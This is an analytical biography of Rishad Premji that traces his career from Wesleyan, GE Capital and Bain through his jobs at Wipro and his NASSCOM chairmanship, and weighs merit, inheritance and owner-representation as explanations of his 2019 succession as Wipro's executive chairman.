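# Rishad Premji: career and chairmanship of Wipro

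## Education, GE Capital, Bain and the move to Wipro in 2007

Rishad Premji is an Indian business executive who has been executive chairman of Wipro since 31 July 2019. Wipro is an IT services company based in Bengaluru that builds, runs and maintains computer systems for other organisations. It has more than 230,000 employees on six continents, according to *Rishad Premji*, a profile by the diaspora network Indiaspora. He is the elder son of Azim Premji, who led the company for 53 years, and he joined it in 2007, twelve years before he succeeded his father. Three competing explanations of the succession are that he earned the post, that he inherited it, and that the owners chose him to represent them. All three depend partly on what he had done before 2007 and how he came to join Wipro.

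### Wipro and the family that controls it

Rishad's grandfather, Mohamed Hasham Premji, founded the company as Western India Vegetable Products Limited in Amalner, Maharashtra, on 29 December 1945. It made vegetable ghee and refined cooking oils. He died suddenly in 1966, and Azim Premji, then 21 and in his last year at Stanford, went home without a degree to take charge. *Student prince*, Mishra's June 2007 column in Business Standard, described the business he took over as dying. In The News Minute's timeline of the company, the first product outside cooking oil is a line of hydraulic and pneumatic cylinders, in 1975.

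Wipro then moved into computers. IBM and other multinationals had supplied the Indian market until new legislation in 1974 put IBM in difficulty, and Business Insider credits Azim Premji with seeing the opening that IBM's exit created. Wipro had little expertise in computers, so it turned to the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) in Bengaluru. With its help, Wipro launched minicomputers, the mid-sized machines of the period, in 1981. IISc's *The Birth of Wipro’s Computer Systems Business* (2019) quotes a 2019 speech in which Azim Premji said that Wipro's IT business "was born in IISc". Wipro set up a subsidiary for software products and exports in 1983. In the 1990s General Electric (GE) began sending software work to Wipro and became its first major software customer. By 2007 Wipro was India's third-largest software exporter, with revenue above $3 billion, more than 70,000 staff and a market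 value of about $20 billion.

The Premji family still controlled Wipro. Press reports in the summer of 2007 put Azim Premji's stake at 80 or 81 per cent, enough to decide any ordinary shareholder vote. Indian company law calls founders or families with such control promoters. According to The Free Press Journal's *Son rise at Wipro*, in March 2015 Azim Premji directly owned only 3.78 per cent and Rishad 0.03 per cent, while entities related to Azim owned close to 70 per cent. The Azim Premji Foundation, the family's philanthropic body, now holds most of the economic interest, meaning the claim on dividends and on the value of the shares, according to a 2026 event biography from One Giant Leap.

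A chairman leads the board, which appoints and supervises management, while a chief executive (CEO) runs the company and answers to the board. An executive chairman leads the board and also works full time for the company. Wipro's *Corporate Governance Report* classes the company's executive chairman as a promoter director and assigns day-to-day operations to a "professional CEO", a manager from outside the family. In 2007, however, Azim Premji was both chairman and CEO. *The apprentice*, a short Business Today article from August 2007, observed that five CEOs had come and gone while he kept the final say.

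### Wesleyan, the London School of Economics and Harvard

Premji went to the Cathedral and John Connon School in Mumbai and then to Wesleyan University in Connecticut, where he earned a bachelor's degree in economics in 1999. Pesci (2009) reported the graduation year in the university's newsletter, in *Quindlen P’07, Premji P’99, Masselli, Alexander ’88, to Receive Honorary Degrees*. His father, Azim Premji, gave the same year in his speech as an honorary degree recipient, which Drake (2009) reproduced in *Honorary Degree Recipients Speak at Commencement*.

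Rishad also spent a year on the General Course at the London School of Economics, according to *Rishad Premji*, a speaker biography from NASSCOM, the trade association of India's technology industry. The course is for undergraduates from other universities, so he presumably took it while studying at Wesleyan.

His last degree was an MBA from Harvard Business School. *Rishad All Set to 'Earn His Stripes'* (Sen and Jayadevan, 2015) quotes Naveen Tewari, a classmate who later co-founded the advertising-technology company InMobi, as saying that Premji studied diligently, "as if he had a bigger mission in front of him". Tewari was speaking in the week Wipro announced Premji's seat on the board, which may have influenced his recollection.

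### GE Capital and Bain

Premji spent four years in the United States at GE Capital, GE's financial arm, in several of its insurance and consumer-lending businesses. There he completed GE's Financial Management Program (FMP), a training scheme for people starting careers in corporate finance. GE has since broken up, but its successors still run the scheme. GE Vernova's *Financial Management Program* traces it back to 1914 and describes two years of four six-month jobs, with coursework alongside. GE Aerospace's *Financial Management Program* lists current possible postings including financial planning and analysis (forecasting results and explaining why they differ from the plan), controllership (keeping the accounts accurate) and internal audit. A trainee at GE Capital around 2000 would have done the lending and insurance versions of these jobs. If the scheme also lasted two years then, it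 took up about half of his time at GE.

Premji also worked for two years at Bain & Company, a management consultancy, on assignments in consumer products, automobiles, telecoms and insurance. The World Economic Forum's *Rishad Premji*, a short biography, places him in the London office. In *Q&A*, a November 2011 Business Standard interview by Mishra, he said that GE had let him see different businesses and learn different aspects of finance, and that Bain had sharpened his critical thinking.

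Neither job was in IT services, and he described his background in that interview as financial services and consulting. Mishra pointed out in the 2007 column that both firms had links to Wipro. GE was the early software customer and Wipro's partner in a medical-equipment venture. Bain had employed Vivek Paul, Wipro's vice chairman until 2005. Mishra did not suggest that these links had got Premji either job.

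### Which job came first

Some online biographies say he took the MBA first, then spent two years at Bain and four at GE Capital. The dates do not rule out this order, since a two-year Harvard MBA followed by six years of work, starting in 1999, would end in 2007.

The confusion may come from Wipro's April 2015 press release announcing his board seat. It mentioned his two years at Bain first, then added that he had "also" worked at GE Capital for four years, and gave no dates. Company biographies often start with the most recent job, so anyone who assumed this one was in chronological order would get the order backwards.

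The better evidence indicates that Premji worked at GE before Bain. In June 2007, a month before Premji started at Wipro, Mishra wrote that Premji had worked for General Electric before Harvard and joined Bain afterward. The Org's *Rishad Premji*, an online career listing, lists him at GE Capital from July 1999 to July 2003 and at Bain from September 2005 to June 2007. The Org is a weak source by itself, since it also lists him as executive chairman from January 2014, more than five years too early. But its GE and Bain dates fit the other evidence. The GE job begins just after he graduated from Wesleyan, both jobs last about as long as Wipro said, and the gap between them is the right length for an MBA.

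Two further details support this order. GE's scheme takes recent graduates, which suits a 22-year-old with an economics degree much better than a Harvard MBA with two years of consulting experience. He also interviewed for the Wipro job in London, where he had worked for Bain, while his GE years were in the United States.

Premji was probably at Wesleyan until 1999, GE Capital until 2003, Harvard until 2005 and Bain until the early summer of 2007. The 1999 date comes from Wesleyan, and the length of each job comes from Wipro. The exact months come only from The Org, and the Harvard years are inferred from the gap between the two jobs.

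### The hiring

In 2006 Azim Premji told the Guardian that nobody could hand an organisation of Wipro's size and complexity "to sons", and that any successor would have to earn the job on merit.

Azim Premji was privately torn about bringing his son into Wipro, according to Founding Fuel's *Not just a family business* (2019), a letter to readers by the journalist Indrajit Gupta. Premji feared that doing so would damage the company's reputation for professional management. Two independent directors (board members with no business or family ties that could sway their judgment), Jagdish Sheth and Ashok Ganguly, counselled him on their own initiative and helped him decide. Gupta and his colleagues had reported the story for the Economic Times at the time, when neither the company nor Rishad would discuss what the board had done. Gupta doesn't name his sources, and he retold the story twelve years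 later in a piece that admires the whole transition, but his account does fit what Azim Premji had told the Guardian.

Rishad said nothing publicly about joining Wipro until the interview with Mishra in November 2011, more than four years later. He described it as a personal decision: he was about 30 and wanted to return to India, and Wipro was planning a mortgage business within its banking and financial services division, which suited his experience. Girish Paranjpe, the head of that division, interviewed him in London. Rishad said he had "only Wipro in mind" and had not looked at many other options, since he saw no reason to be biased against a company merely because of his connection with it. Asked whether his father had influenced him, he replied that he had come "like any other employee".

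In June 2007, Wipro's head of human resources, Pratik Kumar, had given the company's version to Business Standard for *Premji's son to join Wipro* (2007). He said that Wipro had scrutinised Rishad's résumé and put him through several rounds of interviews, including one with Paranjpe, and that his Harvard MBA and years at GE and Bain made his a "strongly-desired profile". Both men named Paranjpe as an interviewer, and neither named anyone else. Kumar also told Mishra that Rishad had been looking for a role in Wipro to fit his age, background and experience. That sounds more like a search for the right place for one candidate than a contest for an open vacancy, though Kumar insisted that the method was the usual one.

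Wipro announced Rishad Premji's appointment on 4 June 2007. In a statement carried by Rediff's *Premji's eldest son Rishad to join Wipro* (2007), the company promised that his rank would match his background and experience. The board had already approved the appointment. Shareholders also had to consent by law because he was a director's relative, and they did so at the annual general meeting in July.

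Premji's post at Wipro was business manager in the banking, finance and insurance division, where he was to serve clients and develop new lines of work. He was to report to Soumitro Ghosh, a senior vice-president. The division had about $500 million in revenue, about 23 per cent of the global IT business, and its clients included JP Morgan, Aviva and Credit Suisse. Because he was related to the chairman, Premji could not receive stock options.

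Rishad Premji started at Wipro on Wednesday 18 July 2007. Azim Premji told reporters the next day, "I have nothing to say," but *Rishad joins Wipro* (2007), an agency report carried by Rediff, noted that he was beaming. When Business Today asked for an interview and a photo shoot with Rishad, the company refused, saying he was "just another employee" and not an authorised spokesperson. Paranjpe told the magazine that Rishad was going through the same induction as any manager at his level and had already met some key customers in India.

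The modest post and the reporting line support that description, but much of the other evidence does not. A new business manager does not normally need the consent of the board and the shareholders, and the head of human resources does not normally hold a conference call to explain his selection. The company would not release a photograph of him. Mishra, who also called him a "prospective top boss", took this as a sign of how serious the company was about the arrangement.

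Most of the press saw Rishad's move to Wipro as part of a succession plan. When Business Today raised the subject, Kumar said Wipro had succession plans for all its senior posts, including the chairman's. Azim Premji was about to turn 62 and would stay until he was 74, but industry sources told Business Standard that he would probably hand over at 65 and that three years would be long enough to groom his son.

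## Jobs at Wipro and the NASSCOM chairmanship, 2007–2019

Premji joined Wipro in July 2007 as a business manager in banking and financial services. He moved to treasury and investor relations as a general manager in 2009, took charge of strategy around the start of 2011 and joined the board on 1 May 2015. He kept the strategy job until he succeeded his father as chairman, and for one of those years he also chaired NASSCOM.

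### The mortgage business and the Citigroup deal

Premji's first task was to help set up a business serving mortgage lenders. He told Mishra in 2011 that it had begun as "a white sheet of paper", with a mandate to find openings in the mortgage market. The team talked to potential customers and people in the industry, which led to what he called a small acquisition.

He did not name the company, but it was almost certainly Gallagher Financial Systems, a firm in South Miami with about 150 employees. Its NetOxygen software handles a loan application from the first enquiry through processing. Wipro completed the purchase in July 2008, a year after Premji arrived, and renamed the business Wipro Gallagher Solutions. Wipro did not disclose the price, but Business Standard's *Wipro buys Gallagher Financial Systems* cited unnamed sources who put it close to $6 million.

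Wipro made a much larger purchase in December 2008, when it agreed to pay about $127 million in cash for Citi Technology Services, the Indian subsidiary that did IT work for Citigroup's offices around the world (Wipro, 2008). Citigroup also agreed to buy IT services from Wipro. TNN's *Premji's son is Wipro's chief strategy officer* (2010) credited Premji with a significant role in both the purchase and the integration, and Sen and Jayadevan later called his role crucial. Neither account explains what he did. He had been at Wipro for less than eighteen months and ranked below general manager, so he was more likely a member of the deal team than the person who made the decision. TNN also linked him to an alliance with the American mortgage company Cenlar and to a drive to raise Wipro's operating margin.

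Later sources disagree about this first job. Wipro's official biography now says he was "General Manager" in banking and financial services. Business Insider's 2014 article *Rishad Premji Led Investments Bring Big Bucks To Wipro* gives him a higher post, head of the whole division. Sen and Jayadevan wrote that he was first assigned to lead mergers and acquisitions.

The earlier evidence contradicts all three. Wipro announced him as a business manager in 2007, and Deccan Herald reported in 2010 that he had joined below the rank of general manager. TNN described him as a business manager who spent a couple of years helping the acquisitions team, which probably explains the claim that he led it. The official biography seems to combine his first department with the rank he held in his second.

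### Treasury and investor relations

That second job was general manager for treasury and investor relations. Business Standard's *Wipro elevates Premji's elder son Rishad as CSO* (2010), published that September, dates the promotion to "last July", presumably July 2009. A profile by Mishra the same week said he had held the post for three years. That cannot be right, because he had been at Wipro for little more than three years and had spent the first part of that time in banking.

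A treasury department manages a company's cash, borrowing and currency risk. In investor relations, Premji answered questions from shareholders outside his family. *In his father's shoes?* (Aravind, 2012) quotes him calling investor relations one of the "funnest" jobs he had done, because he met 100 to 150 investors a quarter and saw the company "from a different lens".

### Chief strategy officer

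On 1 September 2010 Wipro named Premji chief strategy officer of its IT business. Business Standard gave 1 January 2011 as the effective date, while TNN reported that he joined the 32-member management team immediately. In the intervening months, K. R. Lakshminarayana, who was leaving to manage the endowment that funds Azim Premji's philanthropy, handed the role over to him.

Lakshminarayana had run both strategy and acquisitions. Wipro now split the two, giving Premji strategy and making Sridhar Srinivasan interim head of acquisitions while it looked for a permanent one. Saurabh Govil, a senior human resources executive, told Mishra that Premji would work on which markets and industries to pursue and which services to offer. Deccan Herald described the job as Lakshminarayana had held it, with acquisitions among its duties.

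The split lasted only a few months. T. K. Kurien replaced the two joint CEOs of the IT business on 1 February 2011 and reorganised it from 1 April. His plan reunited strategy and acquisitions under Premji, according to Business Standard's *Wipro reorganises IT business structure*. Premji reported to the chief financial officer, Suresh Senapaty, for his function and to Kurien for the business. That November, he told Mishra that he did not work for his father and met him only in larger meetings.

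Aravind quoted Premji as dividing the job into four parts. He looked for a few large moves that could have a "big-bang impact". He ran a fund for internal projects that could pay off within four to six quarters, and his team evaluated, mentored and sometimes ended these projects as a venture capitalist would. He also managed the annual planning cycle and worked on acquisitions.

In his 2011 interview with Mishra, Premji compared Wipro's position, after it had lost ground to a close competitor, to a marathon, in which a runner should keep to his own pace. He wanted to spend more on setting Wipro apart to customers, and to automate and standardise the delivery work behind that. He thought Wipro was unlikely to buy a big banking-software company, because it preferred to offer clients the best available product, even a competitor's. He also said that locals made up a third of Wipro's staff outside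 India and that the company would raise the share to at least half within 12 to 18 months.

By 2014 he was putting more weight on ideas from outside the company. Chatterjee (2014) interviewed him in *Innovation and Internationalisation in the Indian Software Industry* about how an Indian services firm could move into products and share in the results its clients achieved. Premji discussed buying minority stakes in other companies, encouraging employees to start ventures inside Wipro and drawing ideas from large outside groups. The idea of buying minority stakes became Wipro Ventures.

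### Promax, Opus and the board seat

Aravind described Promax Applications Group, an Australian analytics firm, as Premji's first acquisition as chief strategy officer. Wipro paid about $36 million for it, and Premji took journalists' questions on a conference call on 30 April 2012. The deal was small for Wipro, which had spent $150 million in 2011 on the oil and gas IT business of the American contractor SAIC. Premji was already chief strategy officer that year, but Aravind did not attribute the SAIC purchase to him.

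Wipro's purchase of Opus Capital Markets Consultants, announced on 2 December 2013, brought Premji back to the mortgage business. Opus checked loans and assessed their risks for lenders and investors, and employed nearly 500 people, including more than 315 loan underwriters, according to Hughes Hubbard, the law firm that advised Wipro. National Mortgage News' *Wipro to Buy Opus; Cole Taylor Implements Servicing Tech* put the price at $75 million, including an earn-out, which a buyer pays later if the business meets agreed targets. Sen and Jayadevan listed Opus, Promax and Gallagher among the deals he had "spearheaded". The evidence that he led the Opus deal is mainly his position as head of acquisitions, and a senior vice-president, Manoj Punja, explained the purchase publicly.

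The four deals linked to Premji total about $244 million at the reported prices. The Citigroup purchase accounts for more than half of that, and it came more than two years before he became responsible for acquisitions. His clearest contribution was probably to the smallest deal, Gallagher, because it grew out of a business he had helped to start.

An executive familiar with Wipro's strategy team told Business Insider that the team had become less passive under Rishad Premji. The executive said Wipro had previously waited for investment bankers to propose acquisition targets, but now evaluated targets itself.

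Premji joined Wipro's board on 1 May 2015 as a whole-time director, the Indian legal term for a board member who is also a full-time employee. He remained in charge of strategy and acquisitions and took on the technology office, investor and government relations, and Wipro Ventures. He already sat on the boards of Wipro Enterprises, the family's consumer goods and engineering company, and of the medical-equipment venture with GE.

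### Wipro Ventures

Wipro Ventures invests Wipro's own money in software start-ups, mostly in AI, data, cybersecurity and cloud computing. It buys a stake, and Wipro then offers the start-up's product to its large clients. The start-up reaches customers it would struggle to win alone, and the clients get early access to new technology with Wipro's support. Wipro can earn money from the related services work and, if the start-up does well, from selling its stake. The fund has also invested in other early-stage venture funds.

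FBiz's *Wipro sets up $100 mn VC fund* reported in July 2014 that Premji would head the fund, and that no Indian IT firm had set one up before. The fund made its first two investments in 2015, in the data-management company Imanis Data and the AI company Vicarious. By the time Premji became chairman of NASSCOM in April 2018, it had backed 11 start-ups. Quartz described this as far more than competitors such as Infosys and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) had backed.

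Wipro's official biography credits him with conceiving a "$500 Mn fund", but the fund had $100 million when he set it up. Wipro added the rest after he became chairman, starting with $150 million in 2020 and $50 million for younger start-ups in 2022. A further $200 million in 2025 brought the total to $500 million, according to Outlook Business' *Wipro Invests $200 Million in its VC Arm*. Two managers, Biplab Adhya and Venu Pemmaraju, were running the fund by 2020.

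By 2025 the fund had invested in 37 start-ups, placed their products with more than 250 Wipro customers and made 12 "successful exits", according to Entrepreneur India's *Wipro Ventures Secures USD 200 Mn Commitment to Accelerate Startup Investments*. Wipro's own timeline also lists 12 start-ups that larger companies bought, including Demisto, which the security company Palo Alto Networks bought in 2019, and Vicarious, which Alphabet bought. The timeline doesn't include what Wipro paid for its stakes or received for them, so the number of exits doesn't show how much profit the fund made.

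In 2014, before the fund existed, an unnamed executive in Wipro's strategy division told Business Insider that investments under Premji had returned more than ten times their cost over three years. The executive was comparing what Wipro had spent with what the same technologies would cost to buy in 2014, so the figure is an estimate of savings rather than earnings. Wipro called all such figures speculation.

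The article's best example was Axeda, an American company that connected machines to the internet. Wipro paid $5 million for nearly 8 per cent of it in June 2013, and a year later the software company PTC bought Axeda for $170 million. The article put the gain at more than threefold, but 8 per cent of $170 million is $13.6 million, about 2.7 times what Wipro paid.

### Chairman of NASSCOM

NASSCOM had about 2,500 member companies in 2018–19, which together earned 95 per cent of the Indian industry's revenue. Its Executive Council elects the chairman and vice chairman (NASSCOM, 2019). The council's members that year included executives from Infosys, TCS, Accenture, Google, IBM and Microsoft, so the Premji family's shares in Wipro did not give the family control over the vote.

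Premji took office as NASSCOM chairman on 10 April 2018 and handed over on 5 April 2019. He had been vice chairman the year before, and his own vice chairman, Keshav Murugesh of the outsourcing company WNS, succeeded him. If vice chairmen usually become chairman, the 2017 vote that made Premji vice chairman was more important than the vote that made him chairman. He continued to work at Wipro during his term, and NASSCOM's president, Debjani Ghosh, ran the association's permanent staff.

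Premji was most often asked whether Indian companies were using the H-1B, a temporary American visa for skilled workers, to take American jobs. The Trump administration had tightened its scrutiny of applications. In a May 2018 interview, published by BloombergQuint as *Important To Separate Sentiment From Facts On H1-B*, he argued that the Indian IT industry used fewer than 10,000 of the 65,000 visas issued each year, and that although 70 per cent went to Indians, most of them worked for other companies. He compared the 10,000 with the seven million people working in American technology. He did not expect Congress to change the law, but he complained that officials demanded more evidence and reopened settled questions when visas came up for renewal.

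Figures from the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, support his count. The top seven Indian-based companies won approval for 8,468 new H-1B workers in the 2017 financial year, down 43 per cent in two years. Wipro's own number fell from 3,079 to 1,210. But the comparison with seven million workers is misleading, because it sets one year's new arrivals against everyone already employed. H-1B workers can stay for several years, so Indian companies employed considerably more than 10,000 of them at any time.

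His figures for the shortage of American workers also shifted. In May he cited a coming gap of 2.4 million people in science and technology, half of them (1.2 million) in computing. By December he was citing about two million in information and communications technology alone, in an interview with Mint, *Talent will define IT sector's battleground* (2018). He also conceded there that the industry had depended much more on visas three or four years earlier, and that the new scrutiny had raised costs without changing the year's growth.

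When Quartz asked whether automation would end the hiring of thousands of new graduates, Premji called it "an opportunity, not a challenge" and predicted more jobs in digital work. He did not say whether there would be as many entry-level jobs as before. He wanted companies to retrain staff on a large scale and to hire arts graduates to work alongside engineers. In December he told Mint that headcount would stop being a useful measure of an IT company within two or three years, and suggested order bookings and digital revenue instead. This is hard to reconcile with his prediction of more jobs, because headcount becomes less useful as a measure only if companies can grow without adding people at the same rate.

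Premji said little about AI in particular. At a NASSCOM summit in May 2018, he listed it alongside cloud computing and blockchain as part of a modernisation that depended as much on culture and talent as on technology, according to BloombergQuint's *Technology Is No Longer Enabler, But Is The New Business Strategy* (2018). In his late 2018 essay *Bringing people to the core of digital transformation*, he wrote that large companies no longer named budgets as an obstacle but still struggled to find people and change habits, so talent rather than capital would decide which of them succeeded.

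A committee under the former judge B. N. Srikrishna had drafted a law that would require companies to keep a copy of all personal data in India, and to keep "critical" data only there. The government would decide later what counted as critical. Premji objected mainly to leaving this undefined, because companies could not plan around a category that officials might define case by case. He accepted privacy as an important right, but warned in Rediff's *Data protection* (2018) that storage rules could stifle innovation, especially at young companies that rely on data centres abroad.

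Asked about corporate governance, Premji recalled that NASSCOM had been very active after the 2009 accounting scandal at the IT company Satyam, but told Mint that it was not a "gatekeeper or police person" for individual members.

### What NASSCOM did in 2018–19

The association's largest programme that year was FutureSkills, an online training platform that aimed to retrain about two million workers over five years in nine fields, including AI, cybersecurity and data analysis. NASSCOM's *Annual Report 2018-19* lists more than 200,000 registrations, a tenth of the target, but not how many people finished a course. In his farewell statement, Premji said that establishing the platform was the most memorable part of his tenure. He inherited the programme from the previous leadership, since he was already citing it on the day he took office, in an interview with Mishra (*IT industry's dependency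 on visas to decline further*).

In the United States, NASSCOM placed opinion articles, commissioned studies of the industry's effect on jobs and wages, and hosted members of Congress in April 2018 and congressional staff in October. Premji made the same case in interviews. The British government proposed treating skilled workers from inside and outside the European Union alike. NASSCOM had long asked for this and called it a "big victory", though Britain was leaving the EU and had its own reasons to redesign its immigration rules.

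NASSCOM also tried to reduce the industry's dependence on English-speaking markets. It opened two "IT corridors" in the Chinese cities of Dalian and Guiyang to match small Indian companies with local customers. The corridors brought in $4.5 million of business. The industry's exports that year reached about $137 billion, growing slightly faster than the 7 to 9 per cent NASSCOM had forecast, though a one-year chairman could have had little influence on that. Premji mostly spoke for the industry and met its members, and in his closing message he thanked Ghosh and her staff for the advocacy work.

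## Three explanations of how he became chairman

On 6 June 2019, two months after Premji left the NASSCOM chair, Wipro announced that he would succeed his father as executive chairman. After his term ended on 30 July, Azim Premji would stay on the board as a non-executive director with the title of founder chairman. Abidali Neemuchwala would remain chief executive and also become managing director, the title in Indian law for a director with substantial management powers. All these changes needed shareholders' approval.

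The press had expected the succession since 2007. Former colleagues, outside observers and the company itself disagreed about the reason for it.

### Merit

Founding Fuel made the warmest case that Rishad became chairman on merit, in a letter to readers three days after the announcement. It argued that he had "earned his spurs" at NASSCOM and in guiding Wipro's strategy, and that nobody would begrudge him the post. Azim Premji, in *Azim Premji's Letter To Wipro Employees On His Retirement*, credited his son with "new ways of thinking, experience, and competence" and a close knowledge of the company from operations to strategy.

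Supporters could also point to the interviews and tests he faced. *Newsmaker*, a Business Standard profile from April 2015, described his interviews before joining in 2007 as unusual for an heir in India. Mishra (2010), in *All about the rise of Rishad Premji*, reported that he had to pass "a battery of tests" before becoming chief strategy officer. A former Wipro executive told Aravind in 2012 that she did not think anyone at the company saw him as an "inheritor".

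The independent directors matter most to this case. Ashok Ganguly, one of the two who had advised Azim Premji about hiring his son, chaired the board's nomination committee both when Rishad joined the board in 2015 and when he became chairman in 2019. Ganguly had therefore watched Rishad's whole career at Wipro, but he had also helped to start it, so he was partly judging the results of his own advice.

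Founding Fuel's letter describes how Azim Premji consciously groomed Rishad over twelve years to become a "pragmatic owner", which creates a difficulty for its own argument. Someone can earn a job that his father prepared him for, but only if the people assessing him were free to decide that he had failed.

### Inheritance

"It's Premji's own business," another former Wipro executive told Aravind. "How can someone else take over?" He thought the succession followed the chairman's long-term plan. Aravind also reported that after Rishad took questions about the Promax acquisition in April 2012, a Wipro executive phoned one of the journalists for a chat and casually asked how Rishad had done. Companies do not usually ask journalists how a chief strategy officer did on a conference call, and Aravind took the phone call as another step in Rishad's grooming.

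By January 2011, K. Ramachandran, a professor at the Indian School of Business in Hyderabad, had reached the same conclusion, telling The National that Rishad was "clearly" being groomed for the top. He said the strategy job suited this purpose because it gave Rishad a view of the whole business without responsibility for its sales or profits. He called this a known fast track for people who skip operations.

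Family succession is common in Indian business, but Wipro's competitors in IT services had avoided it. The National reported that Infosys did not let its founders' children work there, that no chief executive of TCS had been related to the Tata family, and that Cognizant had no family name attached to it. This comparison mostly concerns managers rather than chairmen, which makes it less damaging to Wipro. Ratan Tata, who led the group that controlled TCS, was chairman of TCS at the time.

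### Representing the owners

The company's own explanation was that Rishad would represent the owners on the board while professional managers ran the business. When Rishad became a director in 2015, Ganguly said in Wipro's announcement that eight years at the company had prepared him to "carry the mantle of ownership in the years ahead". In 2019 Ganguly said Rishad was chosen as chairman because of his knowledge of the industry, grasp of strategy and experience as a leader, and because he was best placed to represent "the interests and fundamental social purpose" of the largest shareholder.

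The phrase "social purpose" refers to the Azim Premji Foundation. By June 2019 the Foundation held 67 per cent of the economic interest in Wipro. This was part of an endowment that IBTimes India reported at 150,000 crore (1.5 trillion) rupees. The family and its related entities held about 74 per cent of the shares, so roughly nine-tenths of the money from that stake would go to philanthropy. In his letter to employees, Azim Premji wrote that Rishad sat on the Foundation's board and would "thus" represent Wipro's largest stakeholder.

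Ordinary inheritance is a poor description of what happened to the money, since Rishad's direct stake was tiny, but it describes the transfer of control much better. A foundation that owns most of a company has good reason to want a representative as chairman, but any trusted member of its board could fill that role. It is hard to separate Rishad's place on the Foundation's board, or in the succession, from the fact that his father set up the Foundation.

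### What Azim Premji had said

Azim Premji was both chairman and chief executive when he told the Guardian in 2006 that he could not hand Wipro "to sons". He probably meant the combined job, which he called complex and global. A year later, he would not tell reporters whether hiring Rishad was part of a succession plan, according to Business Standard's *Premji's son joins Wipro* (2007).

By January 2011 Azim Premji was separating ownership from management. Wipro had just replaced its two joint chief executives, and in a television interview from Davos he denied that the reshuffle had anything to do with promoting his son. Rishad "represents ownership if I am not there", he said, but was still "much too young". He added that it would be foolish to line up a successor "who may never be ready for the job".

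In May 2012, Aravind reported, Azim Premji told Bloomberg that Rishad would be a logical successor one day, but as non-executive chairman. Azim did not plan to step down for at least two years. He was more definite at Davos in January 2013, The Hindu reported. He said Rishad was "not going to be the chief executive officer", because that was not the career plan for him, and would represent ownership instead. He also said that the chief executive at the time, T. K. Kurien, might become managing director.

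The 2013 statement proved the most accurate. In 2019 Rishad became chairman, a professional remained chief executive, and the board used almost the same language about ownership. The remark about the managing director's title also came true, although the title went to Neemuchwala rather than Kurien. Azim Premji had been both chairman and managing director until then.

Rishad became chairman, as predicted in 2012, but as a full-time executive. Neither the announcement nor Azim Premji's letter explains the change from the non-executive post he had described. Rishad was already a full-time director, so the board may simply have kept him on those terms. The difference matters to the representation argument because an owner's representative can supervise managers as a part-time chairman, and most of the case for keeping owners and managers apart supports that arrangement.

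Whether the 2006 statement held depends on what "hand" meant. Azim Premji did make his son his successor, but he gave him only part of the job he himself had held in 2006, and he waited twelve years after hiring him to do so.

### Were there other candidates?

A merit appointment normally involves comparing candidates, but the 2019 announcement names no other candidate and mentions no search. Azim Premji had spoken of "a very systematic process of succession" in 2011, and in 2013 he called succession planning a key responsibility of the board. But in those same interviews he said that Rishad would represent the owners. In 2012 he called Rishad a sensible choice for chairman, seven years before the board announced its decision, so any outsider who wanted the job would have known that Rishad was likely to get it.

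The nomination committee may have discussed alternatives in private. Its minutes from 2006 to 2019 would settle the question, especially if they included a list of candidates or instructions to a search firm. The committee's written description of the role would be just as useful. If the role required someone who could represent the Foundation, few people outside the family could have qualified, and a list of other names would be weak evidence of a real competition. The public evidence points to a single candidate. This is consistent with both inheritance and representation, but it reduces merit to a minimum standard he had to meet.

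### Were the promotions unusual?

Premji rose quickly, from business manager to general manager in about two years and to chief strategy officer about a year later. He was then a few months short of 34, and Aravind described him as one of the youngest people in that job at any large Indian company. He joined the board at 38 and became chairman at 42.

His outside experience explains some of this, since companies often recruit strategy executives from consulting firms such as Bain. A senior source at Wipro told *Newsmaker* that he had "the right education and the right pedigree", which supports the merit and inheritance explanations equally.

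The kind of jobs he held is more revealing than how fast he rose. None of his known posts put him in charge of one of Wipro's large operating divisions, where he would have had to meet revenue and profit targets. That would be a serious gap in a candidate for chief executive, but it matters less for a chairman who represents the owners, because he worked in investor relations, acquisitions, strategy and venture investing, which all concern how a company uses its shareholders' money. His career looks like training for the role his father described in 2011 and 2013, though it left outsiders few results to judge him by.

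Wipro's personnel records could show how unusual the pace was. The fairest comparison would be with managers who joined at his level around 2007 with similar degrees and experience. He once said that he filled in appraisal forms like everyone else. Those forms and the results of the 2010 tests would show whether his superiors rated him above colleagues who advanced more slowly.

### Could shareholders have refused?

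Wipro asked its shareholders to approve Rishad's employment at the annual meeting in July 2007. According to Mishra, Rishad's promotion in 2010 also needed their approval, which "isn't necessarily hard to get" when an executive's father owns nearly 80 per cent of the company.

The arithmetic supports that remark. Under Indian company law, an ordinary shareholder resolution passes if more votes are cast for it than against it, while a special resolution needs at least 75 per cent of the votes cast. The Companies Act of 1956, in force in both 2007 and 2010, generally required a special resolution before a director's relative could take a well-paid post, so the higher threshold probably applied both times.

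If the family had voted all its shares for Rishad and every other shareholder had voted against him, the family would have won by four votes to one with 80 per cent of the shares, or by about three and a half to one with 78 per cent, the figure Aravind gave in 2012. Either margin is enough for a special resolution, so the other shareholders could not have stopped either appointment.

The family's stake later fell below 75 per cent, the most that Indian listing rules now allow promoters to hold in a private-sector company. At about 74 per cent, the family could still pass any ordinary resolution alone, but it could no longer pass a special resolution if all the other shareholders voted against it.

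Shareholders voted on Rishad's appointment as executive chairman, an ordinary resolution, at the annual meeting on 16 July 2019, which Azim Premji chaired. Wipro's *Summary of Proceedings of the 73rd Annual General Meeting* (2019) states that every resolution passed with the "requisite majority" but does not give the counts. The company used electronic voting, which gives each share one vote, instead of a show of hands, which gives each person present one vote. Azim Premji's own appointment as a non-executive director required a special resolution, which needs a larger majority, so in theory the other shareholders could have blocked it more easily than Rishad's appointment.

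The best guide to how they might have voted is the vote on Rishad's routine re-election to the board a year earlier. Wipro's *72nd Annual General Meeting* (2018) breaks down the votes by type of shareholder. It counts the promoters' votes even though it lists them as having an interest in the resolution. The results below also cover Ireena Vittal, an independent director whose reappointment was on the same agenda.

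| Shareholders | Shares held (millions) | Votes cast on Premji (millions) | In favour of Premji | In favour of Vittal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promoters | 3,362 | 2,728 | 100% | 100% |
| Institutions | 717 | 583 | 99.05% | 56.13% |
| Other public shareholders | 445 | 88 | 98.93% | 25.65% |
| All | 4,524 | 3,400 | 99.81% | 90.58% |

The promoters cast 80 per cent of the votes on Rishad's re-election, even though they did not vote about a fifth of their shares. If every shareholder outside the promoter group had voted against him, he would still have won by 2,728 million votes to 1,162 million.

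He would have kept his seat even if the family had abstained, since about 99 per cent of the votes from outside the promoter group were in his favour. This is the best evidence that other investors accepted him, and it came long after his father had publicly named him as a likely chairman. But the vote was only on whether to keep him as a director, and nobody stood against him, so it was a weaker endorsement than a vote to put him in charge would have been.

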